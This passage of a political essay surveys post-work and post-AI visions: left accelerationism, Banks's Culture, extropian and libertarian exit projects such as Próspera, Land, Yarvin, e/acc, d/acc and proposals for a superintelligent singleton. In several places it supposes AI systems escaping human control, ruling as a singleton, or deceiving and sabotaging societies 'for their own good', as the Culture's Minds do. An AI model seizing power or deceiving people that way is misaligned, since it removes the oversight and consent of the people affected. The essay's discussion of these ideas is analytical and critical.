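- **Full automation.** The state would fund research into machines that replace workers, and higher minimum wages would give firms a reason to buy them. Srnicek and Williams cite estimates that machines could do between 47 and 80 per cent of existing jobs, and treat these as an outer limit for a political project. They expect people to keep some work, perhaps including the care of children.
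- **A shorter working week.** They want a three-day weekend with no loss of pay. American workers had cut the week from sixty hours in 1900 to under thirty-five during the Depression, before governments turned to creating jobs instead.
- **A basic income.** It must be enough to live on, go to everyone without conditions, and supplement public services. Otherwise it could become a subsidy to low-paying employers or an excuse to sell off the welfare state.
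- **The end of the work ethic.** People would have to stop believing that they must earn their living by a job, a belief that Srnicek and Williams blame for the defeat of American basic-income plans in the 1970s.

The demands are meant to reinforce each other. Shorter hours reduce the supply of labour, which strengthens workers' bargaining position. A basic income lets people refuse unpleasant jobs, so employers must either pay more for them or automate them. Srnicek and Williams argue that cheap labour now holds automation back, and report that fewer than 10 per cent of the American companies that could benefit from industrial robots had installed them.

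This mechanism works only while employers need workers. Once machines can do a job for less than any worker would accept, refusing the job puts no pressure on the employer. Srnicek and Williams saw part of the problem and suggested that programmers and technicians could still strike against automated transport, while the unemployed could block roads and ports. Programmers' leverage looks less secure now that AI systems can rewrite large programs.

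The basic income is also harder to pay for than they suggest. They say that most research finds it relatively easy to finance, but even Goertzel's modest version would have cost far more than he set aside for it, and a liveable income would cost more. The shorter working week has made more progress. *Post-Work* (2025), by Autonomy, a British research group sympathetic to the cause, reports that such demands were on the political fringes in 2017 and 2018, and that a great many people now see the four-day week as common sense.

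Srnicek and Williams say that their four demands would end neoliberalism, the free-market politics dominant since about 1979, but not capitalism. Bastani's practical proposals are no more drastic. Reviewers quoted on Penguin Random House's page for *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* list worker-owned businesses, people's banks, taxes to protect the planet and universal basic services (free provision of essentials). Radical Art Review (2019) found these steps underwhelming and close to what the Labour Party was already proposing. By 2025 Srnicek had also become more pessimistic. Boucher and McAvan report that in his book *Silicon Empires* he recognises that large technology companies now decide the direction of acceleration.

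### Anarcho-transhumanism and the social singularity

Bastani, Srnicek and Williams all want to use the state. Anarcho-transhumanists reject both the state and capitalism, because they think any institution strong enough to run an automated economy could also control what people do with their bodies and minds. They want everyone to have the means to change themselves and make what they need without needing permission from an employer or an official.

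Violence would remain a problem, because if anyone can make anything, someone can make a plague, and only very intrusive policing could prevent it. William Gillis, an American anarchist writer, answers that a technological singularity needs a "social singularity" as well, a change in human morals great enough that nobody would need to be coerced even if lethal technology were widely available. But the change would have to reach almost everyone, because a society that can survive a few murderers with knives might not survive one person with an engineered virus.

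Inessa Lee, a futurist associated with the California branch of the American Transhumanist Party, trusts authority far more. In her account of "equalism," she predicts that after the singularity, technology and government by AI will distribute resources evenly and end social classes.

### The Culture and its billionaire admirers

People usually picture such a society as something like the Culture, the civilisation in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. Banks described how it works in his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). About thirty trillion people live in the Culture, mostly on Orbitals, artificial rings some three million kilometres across. Machines too simple to be conscious do the manufacturing, so nobody is exploited, and human work is indistinguishable from a hobby. There is no money and no law. People who behave badly stop getting invited to parties,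 and a drone follows a murderer for life to prevent a second murder.

Any citizen may call a vote on any issue, and everyone the result affects, human or machine, has one vote. Minds, AIs far more intelligent than people, run the ships and most of the Orbitals and usually carry out the decisions. Banks wrote that humans on the ships have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

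Critics disagree about whether the Culture, the automated society in Iain M. Banks' novels, is communist or liberal. *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, a scholarly paper named after an internet slogan, argues that it has the features Marx and Engels expected of communism. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* treats it as a liberal utopia governed by its artificial intelligences, the Minds. Banks favoured a planned economy, but he attributed the end of capitalism to life in space rather than to automation. He thought that states and corporations would lose their hold on people who lived there, because ships and habitats are hard to besiege and their inhabitants would have to cooperate to stay alive. If he was right, a fully automated Earth could remain capitalist.

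Some of the richest people in technology admire Banks's Culture novels, although he was a socialist who disliked the very rich. Boucher and McAvan report that Elon Musk called himself a "utopian anarchist" of Banks's kind, Jeff Bezos named Banks as a favourite, Mark Zuckerberg chose one of the novels for his reading list, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind considers the series the best picture of a future after AGI.

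Boucher and McAvan think these men miss the novels' irony. Technology companies expect AI to cause great disruption before it brings abundance, and the Culture offers them a happy ending that seems to justify the disruption. It also makes rule by superintelligent machines look kind and ordinary political conflict unnecessary. Boucher and McAvan pay particular attention to Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which deceives and sabotages other societies for their own good. They argue that a powerful person can take this example as permission to do harm now for the sake of a better future. They also partly blame Banks, because he presents machine minds as equal or superior to human life.

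The evidence for the admiration is strong, but the explanation for it rests on literary interpretation and public remarks. This evidence cannot show that the novels changed any business decision, and Boucher and McAvan do not claim that they did. Much of the admiration may simply come from the fact that few well-known novels show superintelligence turning out well. The admirers leave out a good deal, including the absence of private companies. Banks also told Strange Horizons that the Culture had to be able to prove, not merely assert, that its interference generally did good, and no AI company can offer such proof in advance.

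### Who allocates what stays scarce?

Bastani expects solar power to provide cheap energy and asteroids to provide minerals. Solar power is already cheap, but nobody mines asteroids yet. Banks would solve the shortage of land by building artificial worlds called Orbitals. He calculated that the matter in one Earth would make 1,500 of them, each with twenty times the Earth's surface, but admitted that a strong enough material might be impossible. Even with that much land, only a few people could have the houses with the best views.

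Status is even harder to provide for everyone, because automation cannot increase the number of first places. Banks's fictional society gives ambitious people elaborate games to win and keeps real power away from those who most want it. Advanced chips are a more immediate problem, because AI can usefully consume almost any amount of computing power. Some techno-progressives favour "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of that power. Letting people sell their shares would bring back a market, but banning sales would leave some capacity idle while other people went short.

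Planning is the alternative to markets, and Williams and Srnicek say in their manifesto that any post-capitalism will need it. The economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that planners would fail because, without market prices, they could not know what resources were worth in different uses. Soviet economists tried to solve this problem with linear programming. Let x list the quantity of every good, v the value society places on a unit of each, A the resources used to make a unit of each, and b the resources available. The planner chooses the x that maximizes v·x while keeping Ax ≤ b.

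The solution also gives each resource a "shadow price", the amount by which total value would rise if there were one more unit of it. A resource with some left over has a shadow price of zero, which makes it post-scarce in a precise sense. City-centre land would have a high shadow price. A plan therefore still needs something like prices, but calculates them instead of leaving them to buyers and sellers.

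AI could make the calculation much easier and help estimate A and b, which change constantly and which Hayek thought no central office could know. But people have reason to exaggerate their needs when planners decide what they get, whereas a buyer has to give something up. To correct for this, planners would have to watch people closely.

Left accelerationists' favorite example is Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's socialist government built in Chile in the early 1970s to connect factories with planners and give workers a say. Srnicek and Williams write in *Inventing the Future* that it could use only one mainframe computer and relied mostly on telex machines. When more than 40,000 truck owners went on strike in 1972, the government used the telex network to coordinate deliveries around the blockades. The 1973 coup ended the project. Cybersyn showed that fast communication helps a government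 in an emergency, but it never planned a whole economy.

Srnicek and Williams say they do not know what should replace the market. They list the calculation problem and how to measure value among the questions the left still has to research. Later writers have been more confident about planning. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argued that giant companies already plan internally on the scale of national economies. This is a fair point about logistics, but Walmart buys from suppliers at market prices and can see what its customers will pay. The economic historian Aaron Benanav wants planned cooperation to replace private property and money, and would not wait for full automation. He would start from the goal of a world in which everyone lives in dignity, then ask which technical changes it requires.

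These writers would use computers to help people plan but would not let AI choose the goals. The choice of goals is contained in v. Whether a hospital or a research laboratory gets the scarce chips depends on how much society values each, and no algorithm can settle that from the facts alone. Banks thought earlier planned economies had lacked the constant participation of ordinary citizens in setting the goals. But an economy has millions of products, and citizens could vote on only a few broad priorities. Whoever translated those priorities into the remaining values would hold much of the power, and in the Culture machines usually do this.

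## Free markets, exit and acceleration

Libertarians think nobody should choose goals for a whole economy. If people own themselves and their property, deal with each other by agreement and can leave any arrangement they dislike, nobody has to decide for everyone whether a hospital or a laboratory should get scarce computer chips. Libertarian transhumanists extended this idea from goods to bodies, laws and eventually planets. Right-wing accelerationists, some of whom began as libertarians, trust the market because they think competition and machine intelligence drive each other forward. They think people should help this process or at least stop resisting it.

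### Self-ownership and the open society

Extropy was Max More's word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Bell and Taillandier count Nietzsche, Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, who defended self-interest as a moral ideal, among More's main influences. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) argued that people who want to remake themselves with powerful technologies need some limit on how they do so. He proposed respect for spontaneous order, which is order that nobody designed, such as that of prices and languages. His proposal partly answers Hughes's complaint that transhumanists cannot consistently redesign biology and leave the market alone. More expected enormous social changes, and he saw their scale as a reason not to let anyone direct them centrally.

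Five years later More (1996) told the extropians' mailing list that he would replace spontaneous order with a broader principle, self-ownership. This means that people have the same rights over their own bodies and labour that owners have over property. The principle justifies both the extropians' support for free markets and their transhumanism, because people who own themselves may sell their labour to whoever will pay for it and may alter their own bodies and brains.

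The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in the 1990s that self-ownership settles much less about who owns the rest of the world. Someone who fully owns themselves but owns nothing else needs permission from the owners of land and tools to do almost anything. Today such a person can at least offer to work. If machines did all the work, self-ownership would still protect them from assault and compulsory surgery, but it would not give them a way to get food.

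The draft used the term "self-ownership", which a 1998 reply on the mailing list defended as mainly a psychological matter of self-direction. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), the best-known statement of extropianism, calls the principle "self-direction" instead. Its other six principles are perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society and rational thinking.

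Most of the politics in Max More's extropian principles is in the one called "Open Society". More rejects rule by experts because no group can understand an economy made up of people as complex as themselves. He prefers many simultaneous experiments to one plan, and would let people join strict or hierarchical communities as long as they can leave. He calls this framework an "extropia", in contrast to a finished utopia. He also says he does not treat any particular economic structure as an end in itself, so the principles do not commit readers to the anarcho-capitalism that Bell and Taillandier find in most extropian writing.

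### Counting the cost of a ban

The extropians also had a rule for deciding when to restrict a technology, a reaction to the precautionary principle found in many environmental treaties. The strong version of that principle, which its supporters adopted at Wingspread in 1998, calls for precautions against a threatened harm even before scientists have established the cause, and requires whoever wants to introduce the activity to prove it safe. The Extropy Institute held a summit on the subject in 2004. The institute's *Support our future* lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Ronald Bailey, Hughes's opponent on democratic control of enhancement, among the keynote participants.

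*The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which came out of that summit, places the burden of proof on those who propose a restriction. Under the principle, regulators should give the benefits lost through a ban as much weight as the harm it prevents, and treat natural and man-made risks alike. They should consider restrictions only where harm is both reasonably likely and severe, and set a date to review each decision. They should also consider that restrictions can cause deaths, for instance by keeping a country poor. Econlib (2007) interprets the principle as an application of opportunity cost, the value of what people give up by choosing one option over another.

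Suppose a ban would prevent a harm of size H that has probability p, but would forgo benefits B and impose other costs C. The ban is worthwhile if pH > B + C. A strong precautionary principle would justify the ban because the harm is possible, without estimates of p, B or C. The extropians were right that this is a poor way to decide about a vaccine or a new crop.

The document's triage rule is less convincing for very large risks. It puts "known and proven threats" ahead of hypothetical ones, and immediate threats ahead of distant ones. A one per cent chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who now die from all causes in a year. The inequality would make that risk urgent, but the triage rule ranks it below known threats because it is hypothetical. The document also favours action against irreversible harms, but does not specify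 how to weigh a threat that is both uncertain and irreversible. Its preferred remedies, compensation and learning from experience, work only if people survive.

Some later supporters have gone further than More, who only asks regulators to weigh both sides. An advocate interviewed in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two* describes risk as an opportunity to embrace and accepts that progress has unavoidable downsides. The people who suffer those downsides may not be the ones who benefit.

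### Leaving as a check on power

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea of a society of many experiments its classic form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked readers to suppose that anyone could imagine a community into existence, and that every member could leave to imagine a better one. Only communities that nobody wanted to leave would last. They would compete for members, so each person could get roughly what they added to the community, since a rival would offer more to anyone who got less. Nozick concluded that the best utopia is a framework in which people try out different utopias. He knew that real communities are few, that people know little about the alternatives, and that some communities would try to keep their members in. He therefore wanted a minimal state to protect the right to leave.

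More applied this framework to space. According to Bell and Taillandier, he thought Earth would probably stay "statist" but that an interplanetary civilisation would have room for every kind of society. Tom W. Bell did not want to wait for space travel and proposed a settlement in international waters called Extropia, which he described as "the last free place on Earth". It would be "a society based on real consent", and similar communities would join it in a loose alliance with free trade and offshore banking.

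All of them relied on exit, a term from the economist Albert Hirschman, who contrasted it with voice, meaning complaint and voting. Suppose a resident's life is worth u under the present ruler and v under the best available alternative, and m is the burden of moving, including the loss of friends, work and language. The resident leaves only when v − m > u. The ruler can therefore make the resident's life worse by up to u − v + m without losing the resident. Exit works well when moving is easy and good alternatives will admit newcomers.

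The threat of exit also works only if the ruler wants the resident to stay. In Nozick's model people receive what they contribute, so someone whose labour has become worthless gains nothing by threatening to take it elsewhere. Leaving would be even harder in space, where moving costs would be very high. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has warned that whoever controls the oxygen in a settlement could control everyone who breathes it.

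Tom W. Bell wanted people to be able to leave a legal system without moving house. In *Privately Produced Law* (1991), he argued that a state could hire contractors for its army, police and currency and still be a state, because its power lies in making the law. Instead of the state making law, he proposed that private courts compete for customers. Anyone can declare a winner in a dispute, so a court could sell only judgments that people respected for their wisdom and impartiality. Offenders would compensate their victims, insurers would cover losses from crime, and nobody would deal with people who ignored judgments.

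As evidence, Bell pointed to American arbitration associations, which took on about 90,000 cases in 1989, and to Anglo-Saxon England, where groups of ten or twelve people guaranteed each other's good behaviour and paid each other's fines. This gave the groups a reason to expel persistent criminals, and nobody would trade with a man who had no guarantors.

Bell's history also shows why the system ended. Weak victims often could not make strong offenders come to court, and kings charged a fee for forcing them to attend. Royal courts could later use tax money to undercut their rivals, and they could use violence. Bell says Henry II settled his dispute with Archbishop Becket over church courts by having him killed. The economists William Landes and Richard Posner objected that modern arbitration also depends on state courts to enforce its decisions. Bell thought others had answered them, but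 his account of England supports their doubts, because customers did not choose the royal courts' monopoly.

### From floating cities to Próspera

Patri Friedman, whom Hughes named among the libertarians who took over the transhumanist association, tried to build something like Extropia. He complained that the world has only 193 "firms", meaning countries, and that starting a new one is almost impossible. bzh.life's *Утопія техноолігарха* reports that Peter Thiel gave $500,000 to Friedman's seasteading institute in 2008, and that by the early 2010s both men had turned to projects on land because building at sea cost too much. Krytyka Polityczna's *Miasta wolności, czyli mokry sen miliarderów* (2026), a hostile account, also blames engineering problems, unclear legal status and a shortage of people who wanted to live on the open sea.

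The few attempts also ran into trouble with governments. French Polynesia signed a preliminary agreement with the institute in 2017 but let it lapse after local opposition. In 2019 the Thai navy removed a small floating home that an American and his partner had anchored in international waters off Phuket, and the authorities accused the couple of threatening national sovereignty.

The projects on land were charter cities, which are districts with their own laws inside an existing country. The economist Paul Romer popularised the idea in 2009 as a way for poor countries to import institutions that work elsewhere. Honduras became the main test. Its Supreme Court struck down a first version in 2012, and two months later Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the constitutional chamber. In 2013 Congress passed a new law creating zones known as ZEDEs, and the court, with its new judges,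 upheld it.

Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, was the first zone. Bloomberg Law's *Libertarian City Dream in Honduras Becomes $11 Billion Nightmare* reports that Próspera's founders raised more than $120 million. It also reports that President Juan Orlando Hernández and his allies chose the committee overseeing the zones, whose 21 members included three of his close associates and American conservatives such as the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist. According to Krytyka Polityczna, the main investor is Pronomos Capital, a fund with money from Thiel and Marc Andreessen.

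Próspera comes close to Bell's idea of competing legal systems. In *Honduras Próspera*, chief executive Erick Brimen explains that regulated companies can choose Honduran law, the rules of any of about thirty developed countries, or rules written for them. He puts the effective income tax at 5 per cent for individuals and 1 per cent for companies. Mondaq's *Arbitration In Próspera* (2026) explains that private arbitration is the default for many disputes, even when the contract doesn't mention it. Bell had recommended the Honduran zones in an essay on competing legal systems.

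Residents have less say than they would in an ordinary town. Brimen writes that they will "eventually" elect five of the nine council members, while the company appoints the other four. Once the population reaches ten thousand, residents will be able to vote to repeal any rule. Lukas Wiehler, a German reporter who visited, says in BTC-ECHO's *Diese Insel ist ein libertärer (Fieber)Traum* that landowners fill some seats, with votes weighted by plot size, and that residents democratically elect only a minority of the council. Some people there told him that majority votes endanger business plans.

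Few people live in the zone, so whether they can really leave hardly matters yet. Brimen counted 2,399 residents in March 2026, but only 255 were physical residents, and the rest had registered online. Wiehler put the permanent population at about 40. The figures may differ because a person can hold a residence permit and live elsewhere. Brimen also reports 483 registered companies, up 140 per cent in a year, so the zone has attracted far more interest for its rules than as a place to live. One clinic offers gene therapy that many countries have not approved, for about €25,000.

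The zone has lost its legal basis. Hondurans elected Xiomara Castro president in 2021 after she promised to abolish the ZEDEs, and Congress repealed the ZEDE law in 2022. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the beginning. La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* (2026) reports that companies there still operate, but without the terms that had attracted them. Brimen told the newspaper that the zone had about 3,500 jobs at its peak and that the repeal kept out another $1 billion of investment.

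His company took Honduras to the World Bank's investment tribunal. It first claimed $10.7 billion and now wants its rights restored or $1.63 billion in compensation. Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025) argues that Honduras promised the investors fifty years of legal stability and that Castro's government packed the court. Politicians had also chosen the members of the court that earlier approved the zones, so each side can make that complaint.

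The tribunal has ruled for the company on procedure. It decided that the investors did not have to try Honduran courts first, according to Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras' Objection To Island City Investors' $10B Claim* (2025). In April 2026 it refused to hear Honduras's objections separately from the main case, according to Mealey's *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026). It had not decided the claim itself by October.

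A change of government has not resolved the zone's legal problems. President Nasry Asfura signed the tribunal's convention again in March 2026, reversing Castro's withdrawal, but *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) still described the zones as legally void in September. That month the state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint for treason and usurping public functions against two people linked to Próspera. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports allegations that they kept acting as officials after the ruling and that one swore in the other as the zone's "civil prosecutor". The company replied that it was not a party to the complaint, asked for talks and offered to bring in more than $1 billion.

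Supporters can fairly say that Honduras never let the experiment finish. But the case shows that a private jurisdiction depends on its host state's permission, and that when the permission ends it turns to other states for help, here through a treaty. Exit also did nothing for the zone's neighbours. Perdomo reports in *ZEDE Próspera* that the zone has taken in 3.1 per cent of Roatán, and quotes a 74-year-old fisherman: "One cent doesn't stand a chance against a dollar". People like him had never joined the zone, so they could not leave it and had to rely on voting.

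Investors still back plans for new cities. Praxis, a "digital nation" based in New York and backed by cryptocurrency investors, signed a deal to build a city in Uruguay (Bubola, 2026, *Tecno-utopistas querem construir uma cidade para o mundo pós-IA*). The city will be part of an existing development, +Colonia, and be inspired by the values and aesthetics of Western culture, according to La República's *La comunidad tecnológica Praxis eligió Uruguay para construir su ciudad del futuro* (2026).

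### Land's machine and Yarvin's company-state

In his 2009 essay *The Education of a Libertarian*, Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and looked to cyberspace, outer space and the sea for an escape from politics. Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, had already proposed an alternative to democracy in *Patchwork* (2008). It would replace existing countries with thousands of small sovereign states, each owned by a joint-stock company. Shareholders would appoint a chief executive with full authority and could dismiss one who lost money. Residents would have no vote but could move elsewhere, and Yarvin argued that the fear of losing them would make the company govern well.

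Yarvin's proposal removes the safeguard that Nozick thought necessary, because no authority stands above the companies that run the states to protect the right to leave. Yarvin relied on reputation instead, arguing that a state that imprisoned its customers would attract no new ones. He also suggested cryptographic locks that would let shareholders disable the army's weapons, so that they could control the chief executive who commanded it.

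A company-state has no financial reason to keep residents who cost more than they earn. Yarvin saw this and, after some grim jokes, suggested permanently confining such people in virtual reality as a humane alternative to killing them. He had in mind a minority who could not support themselves, but full automation could put nearly everyone except the shareholders in that position.

Nick Land, the British philosopher Williams and Srnicek wrote their manifesto against, adopted much of Yarvin's politics in *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012). The essay is also sympathetic to claims about inherited racial differences. Land had developed his main theory earlier, in essays such as *Machinic Desire* (1993), where he described the history of capitalism as an artificial intelligence assembling itself, with human beings as its temporary materials.

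The argument has four steps. Firms reinvest their profits, so capital grows. Markets reward whatever works better, so the system learns without anyone directing it. Much of what it learns is how to make better machines, which raise profits and start the cycle again. At some point the machines do the investing and inventing themselves, and the process no longer needs people. On this view, capital and machine intelligence are stages of a single self-driving process, which politics can slow only for a time.

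The feedback is real, and the third step describes AI investment well, but feedback does not give the process a purpose. A forest fire also feeds on its own heat, and it stops when it reaches a river. Markets have depended on states to define property, enforce contracts and rescue banks, and governments have closed or redirected markets for long periods, as most combatants did in the Second World War. Land would answer that such interruptions are temporary and that slower countries lose. If so, the theory depends on permanent competition, and a world that agreed on limits could escape the process.

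Land also uses competition to answer the fear that a superintelligence might pursue a worthless goal. In *Against Orthogonality* (2013), he argued that a mind devoted only to improving itself would defeat one that spent effort on anything else. He overlooked that intelligence is useful for almost any goal. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would also have reason to improve itself until no rivals remained, and could make paperclips afterwards.

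### Effective accelerationism and the techno-optimists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 as a more cheerful version of these ideas. Its name mocks effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk. Its best-known founder wrote as Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which he wrote with another pseudonymous author, bases the politics on thermodynamics. It argues that life captures usable energy and turns it into growth, that matter organises itself in ways that do this better, and that markets and technology continue the process on a larger scale. People should therefore accelerate the process, it concludes, and climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy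 of a planet, a star or a galaxy. The paper expresses no special loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

The physics comes largely from Jeremy England, who in 2013 derived a minimum for the heat that anything must release when it copies itself. Let Δq be the heat released per copy, T the temperature, k Boltzmann's constant, Δs the change in the system's internal entropy, g the rate of copying and δ the rate at which copies fall apart into their ingredients. Then

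Δq/(kT) + Δs/k ≥ ln(g/δ).

Something that multiplies fast and lasts well must therefore release at least a certain amount of heat. This is only a minimum, so releasing more heat does not necessarily make something multiply faster. A bonfire, for example, releases a lot of heat but does not reproduce. England calculated that the bacterium *E. coli* releases less than six times the minimum, which suggests that evolution can favor using energy efficiently as well as using more of it. Societies also do not always use more energy as they grow richer. Energy use per person in the United States has fallen since the 1970s, while income per person has more than doubled.

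Even if the tendency is as strong as Verdon thinks, it gives nobody a reason to help. If the outcome is inevitable, help is unnecessary, and if people can prevent it, they need to know whether it is good. Capturing energy effectively does not make something good, since tumours and invasive weeds do it too. To argue that people have a duty to help, e/acc must also assume that whatever captures more energy is better, which does not follow from thermodynamics.

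Supporters of acceleration can still argue that groups that refuse to accelerate will disappear. This is a serious practical concern, but it justifies accelerating only as much as one's rivals do, and it is equally a reason to seek an agreement with them. The groups that win might also have nothing that people value. Bell and Taillandier report Bostrom's doubt that the "invisible hand" would preserve leisure and play, which are valuable but do not help anyone compete.

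Andreessen, who co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a more conventional case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He listed Land and Verdon, the latter by his pseudonym, among his "patron saints". He also borrowed Land's idea of a "techno-capital machine" but reversed its meaning, saying that the machine works for people. He argued that markets and technology have ended most material poverty, and he wanted energy use to rise a thousandfold. He counted existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas that hold people back. He argued that AI could save lives and called deaths caused by slowing it a form of murder.

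Andreessen's argument about the harm done by delaying technology does not depend on thermodynamics. The extropians made the same argument against bans, but they also required an estimate of the harm a technology could do if it were allowed. That estimate should include deaths from a released pathogen, just as the case against a ban includes deaths from a delayed medicine. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus for the claim that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, leaving the rest to society. Nordhaus's estimate covers American business from 1948 to 2001, when competitors could copy most innovations and firms had to pay workers to use them. It is weak evidence about systems that replace the workers and that only a few companies can afford to build.

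### Buterin's defensive version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied six weeks later in *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does harm, but thought the direction of progress matters as much as its speed. He called his alternative d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

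Buterin's argument depends on the balance between attack and defence. Small communities can govern themselves where defence is easy, as in the Swiss mountains, but where attack is easy, people have to choose between constant danger and a ruler strong enough to protect them. He concluded that people who want freedom should speed up technologies that help defenders, such as vaccines, air filtration, secure software, and tools that let people check information without trusting a central authority. Unlike Andreessen, he took extinction by AI seriously and put its probability at roughly 10 per cent.

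Many technologies can be used for both attack and defence. An AI system that finds a thousand vulnerabilities in Linux helps defenders if they repair the code first and attackers if they do not, so much depends on how quickly people install updates. Private investors may also keep funding whatever sells, whether or not it is defensive. Buterin partly addressed these problems in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), which suggested making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved insufficient, he wanted it to be possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, by requiring chips to receive regular authorisation from several international bodies. He presented this as a temporary emergency measure, but it would give those bodies the kind of central power that d/acc was meant to make unnecessary.

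### From online movement to government policy

e/acc never had members or officers, so its influence is hard to separate from that of the investors who took it up. Verdon turned to Extropic, his company, which in October 2025 presented chips that use the random thermal motion of electrons to compute. Andreessen backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at his firm, became a White House adviser on AI, and Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office. Technology investors also began to finance candidates who oppose strict AI laws.

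The policy that resulted in 2025 favoured rapid AI development, as e/acc did, but relied much less on markets. Officials described AI as a national race against China. They continued to control exports of advanced chips, and in August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. Land and Yarvin had expected competition to weaken large states, but by 2026 the United States was using faster AI development to increase its own power.

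## Rule by a single superintelligence

Like right-wing accelerationists, people who want a single supreme authority expect competition to carry machine intelligence beyond human control. Most accelerationists welcome this, but supporters of a single authority think someone has to stop it. In their view, rival states and companies will neglect safety to stay ahead, and one of them will eventually release something that kills everyone. Some would give the power to prevent this to a world government. Others would prefer a superintelligence with good goals, which would understand more than any government and might have no interests of its own.

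Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common ruler live in such fear of each other that almost any ruler would be an improvement. I. J. Good applied similar reasoning to AI when he proposed one machine under United Nations control. He expected people to stay in charge of the machine, but some later supporters of the idea do not.

### Yudkowsky's singularitarians

The extropian Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher, later used it as the name of a movement. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which he wrote at twenty, defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to achieve it. A singularitarian also had to see the singularity as a natural event brought about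 by technology, with no religious meaning, and be willing to share everyone else's fate. Yudkowsky refused the name to anyone who wanted a private singularity that left the rest of humanity behind.

Yudkowsky was hardly proposing a supreme ruler. He wrote that neither he nor any institution had authority over other singularitarians. He expected nanotechnology to cause a short, planet-wide war, but he opposed banning it because he thought a ban would leave its development to rogue states and terrorists.

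Two of his arguments nevertheless led towards a machine ruler. He thought that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that superintelligence should come first because "at least intelligence can have conscience". He also believed in what he called the sovereignty of intelligence. He thought that less intelligent ancestors, and even his younger self, had been wrong about almost everything important, so he expected greater minds to find that he was wrong too. He was even open to the idea that superintelligences might be right to destroy humanity.

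The argument from intelligence is the weaker one. People can be brilliant and cruel, and being better at achieving goals does not give a mind better ones. Yudkowsky soon began to worry about this. On the day he published the principles, he had also announced an open-source route to the singularity on a mailing list, with 2010 as its target date (*The Plan to Singularity*, 2000). About a year later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he was asking how to design a benevolent AI. By 2025, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares wanted an international ban on building superintelligence.

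Some people still call themselves singularitarians without wanting a machine to govern. The techno-progressive David Wood has "singularitarian" on his business card, according to Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*.

### What counts as a singleton

Discussions of this kind of rule use Nick Bostrom's term "singleton", which *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. The United Nations is not a singleton, because powerful members can ignore it.

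Bostrom's definition of a singleton specifies how much power the agency has but not who holds it. A democratic world republic, a global dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would all qualify. Bostrom also counted a moral code that people everywhere shared and enforced effectively. He thought that life originating on Earth would probably form a singleton eventually, and that this could be good or bad. A singleton could end arms races and stop competition from wearing away everything people value, but nobody could escape one that governed badly.

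### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that the builders of a machine singleton should base its goals on humanity's wishes rather than their own opinions. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed.

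He explained the difference between a wish and an extrapolated wish with two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should give him box B. Harder cases involve changes in values as well as facts, so the AI would also have to estimate how uncertain it was about what a person would want, how much that person's wishes conflicted, and how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The AI was meant to need much more agreement to act than to refrain from acting.

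Yudkowsky had practical reasons for this indirect method. If the citizens of ancient Athens had built a superintelligence and given it their own moral code, it might have preserved slavery forever. A procedure that includes moral growth avoids this mistake, and one that counts everybody's wishes equally gives rival groups less reason to fight over who builds the machine. He also intended the method as a first step, since the AI would carry out whatever the extrapolated wishes called for, which might be a successor with much less power.

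The proposal depends on how far people would come to agree, and the evidence is mixed. Many societies that once accepted slavery now condemn it, so some convergence happens. But professional philosophers, who have thought about ethics for longer than most people, still disagree about its foundations. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 31 per cent leaned towards judging acts by their consequences, 32 per cent towards duties and 37 per cent towards virtues. Supporters can answer that philosophers with different theories often agree about practical matters, and that a machine would need agreement only on things like preventing extinction. That is reasonable, but it narrows the proposal. A machine that acted only on near-universal wishes would protect people more than govern them, and if it found no agreement it would do nothing, leaving the next developer free to build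 a different one.

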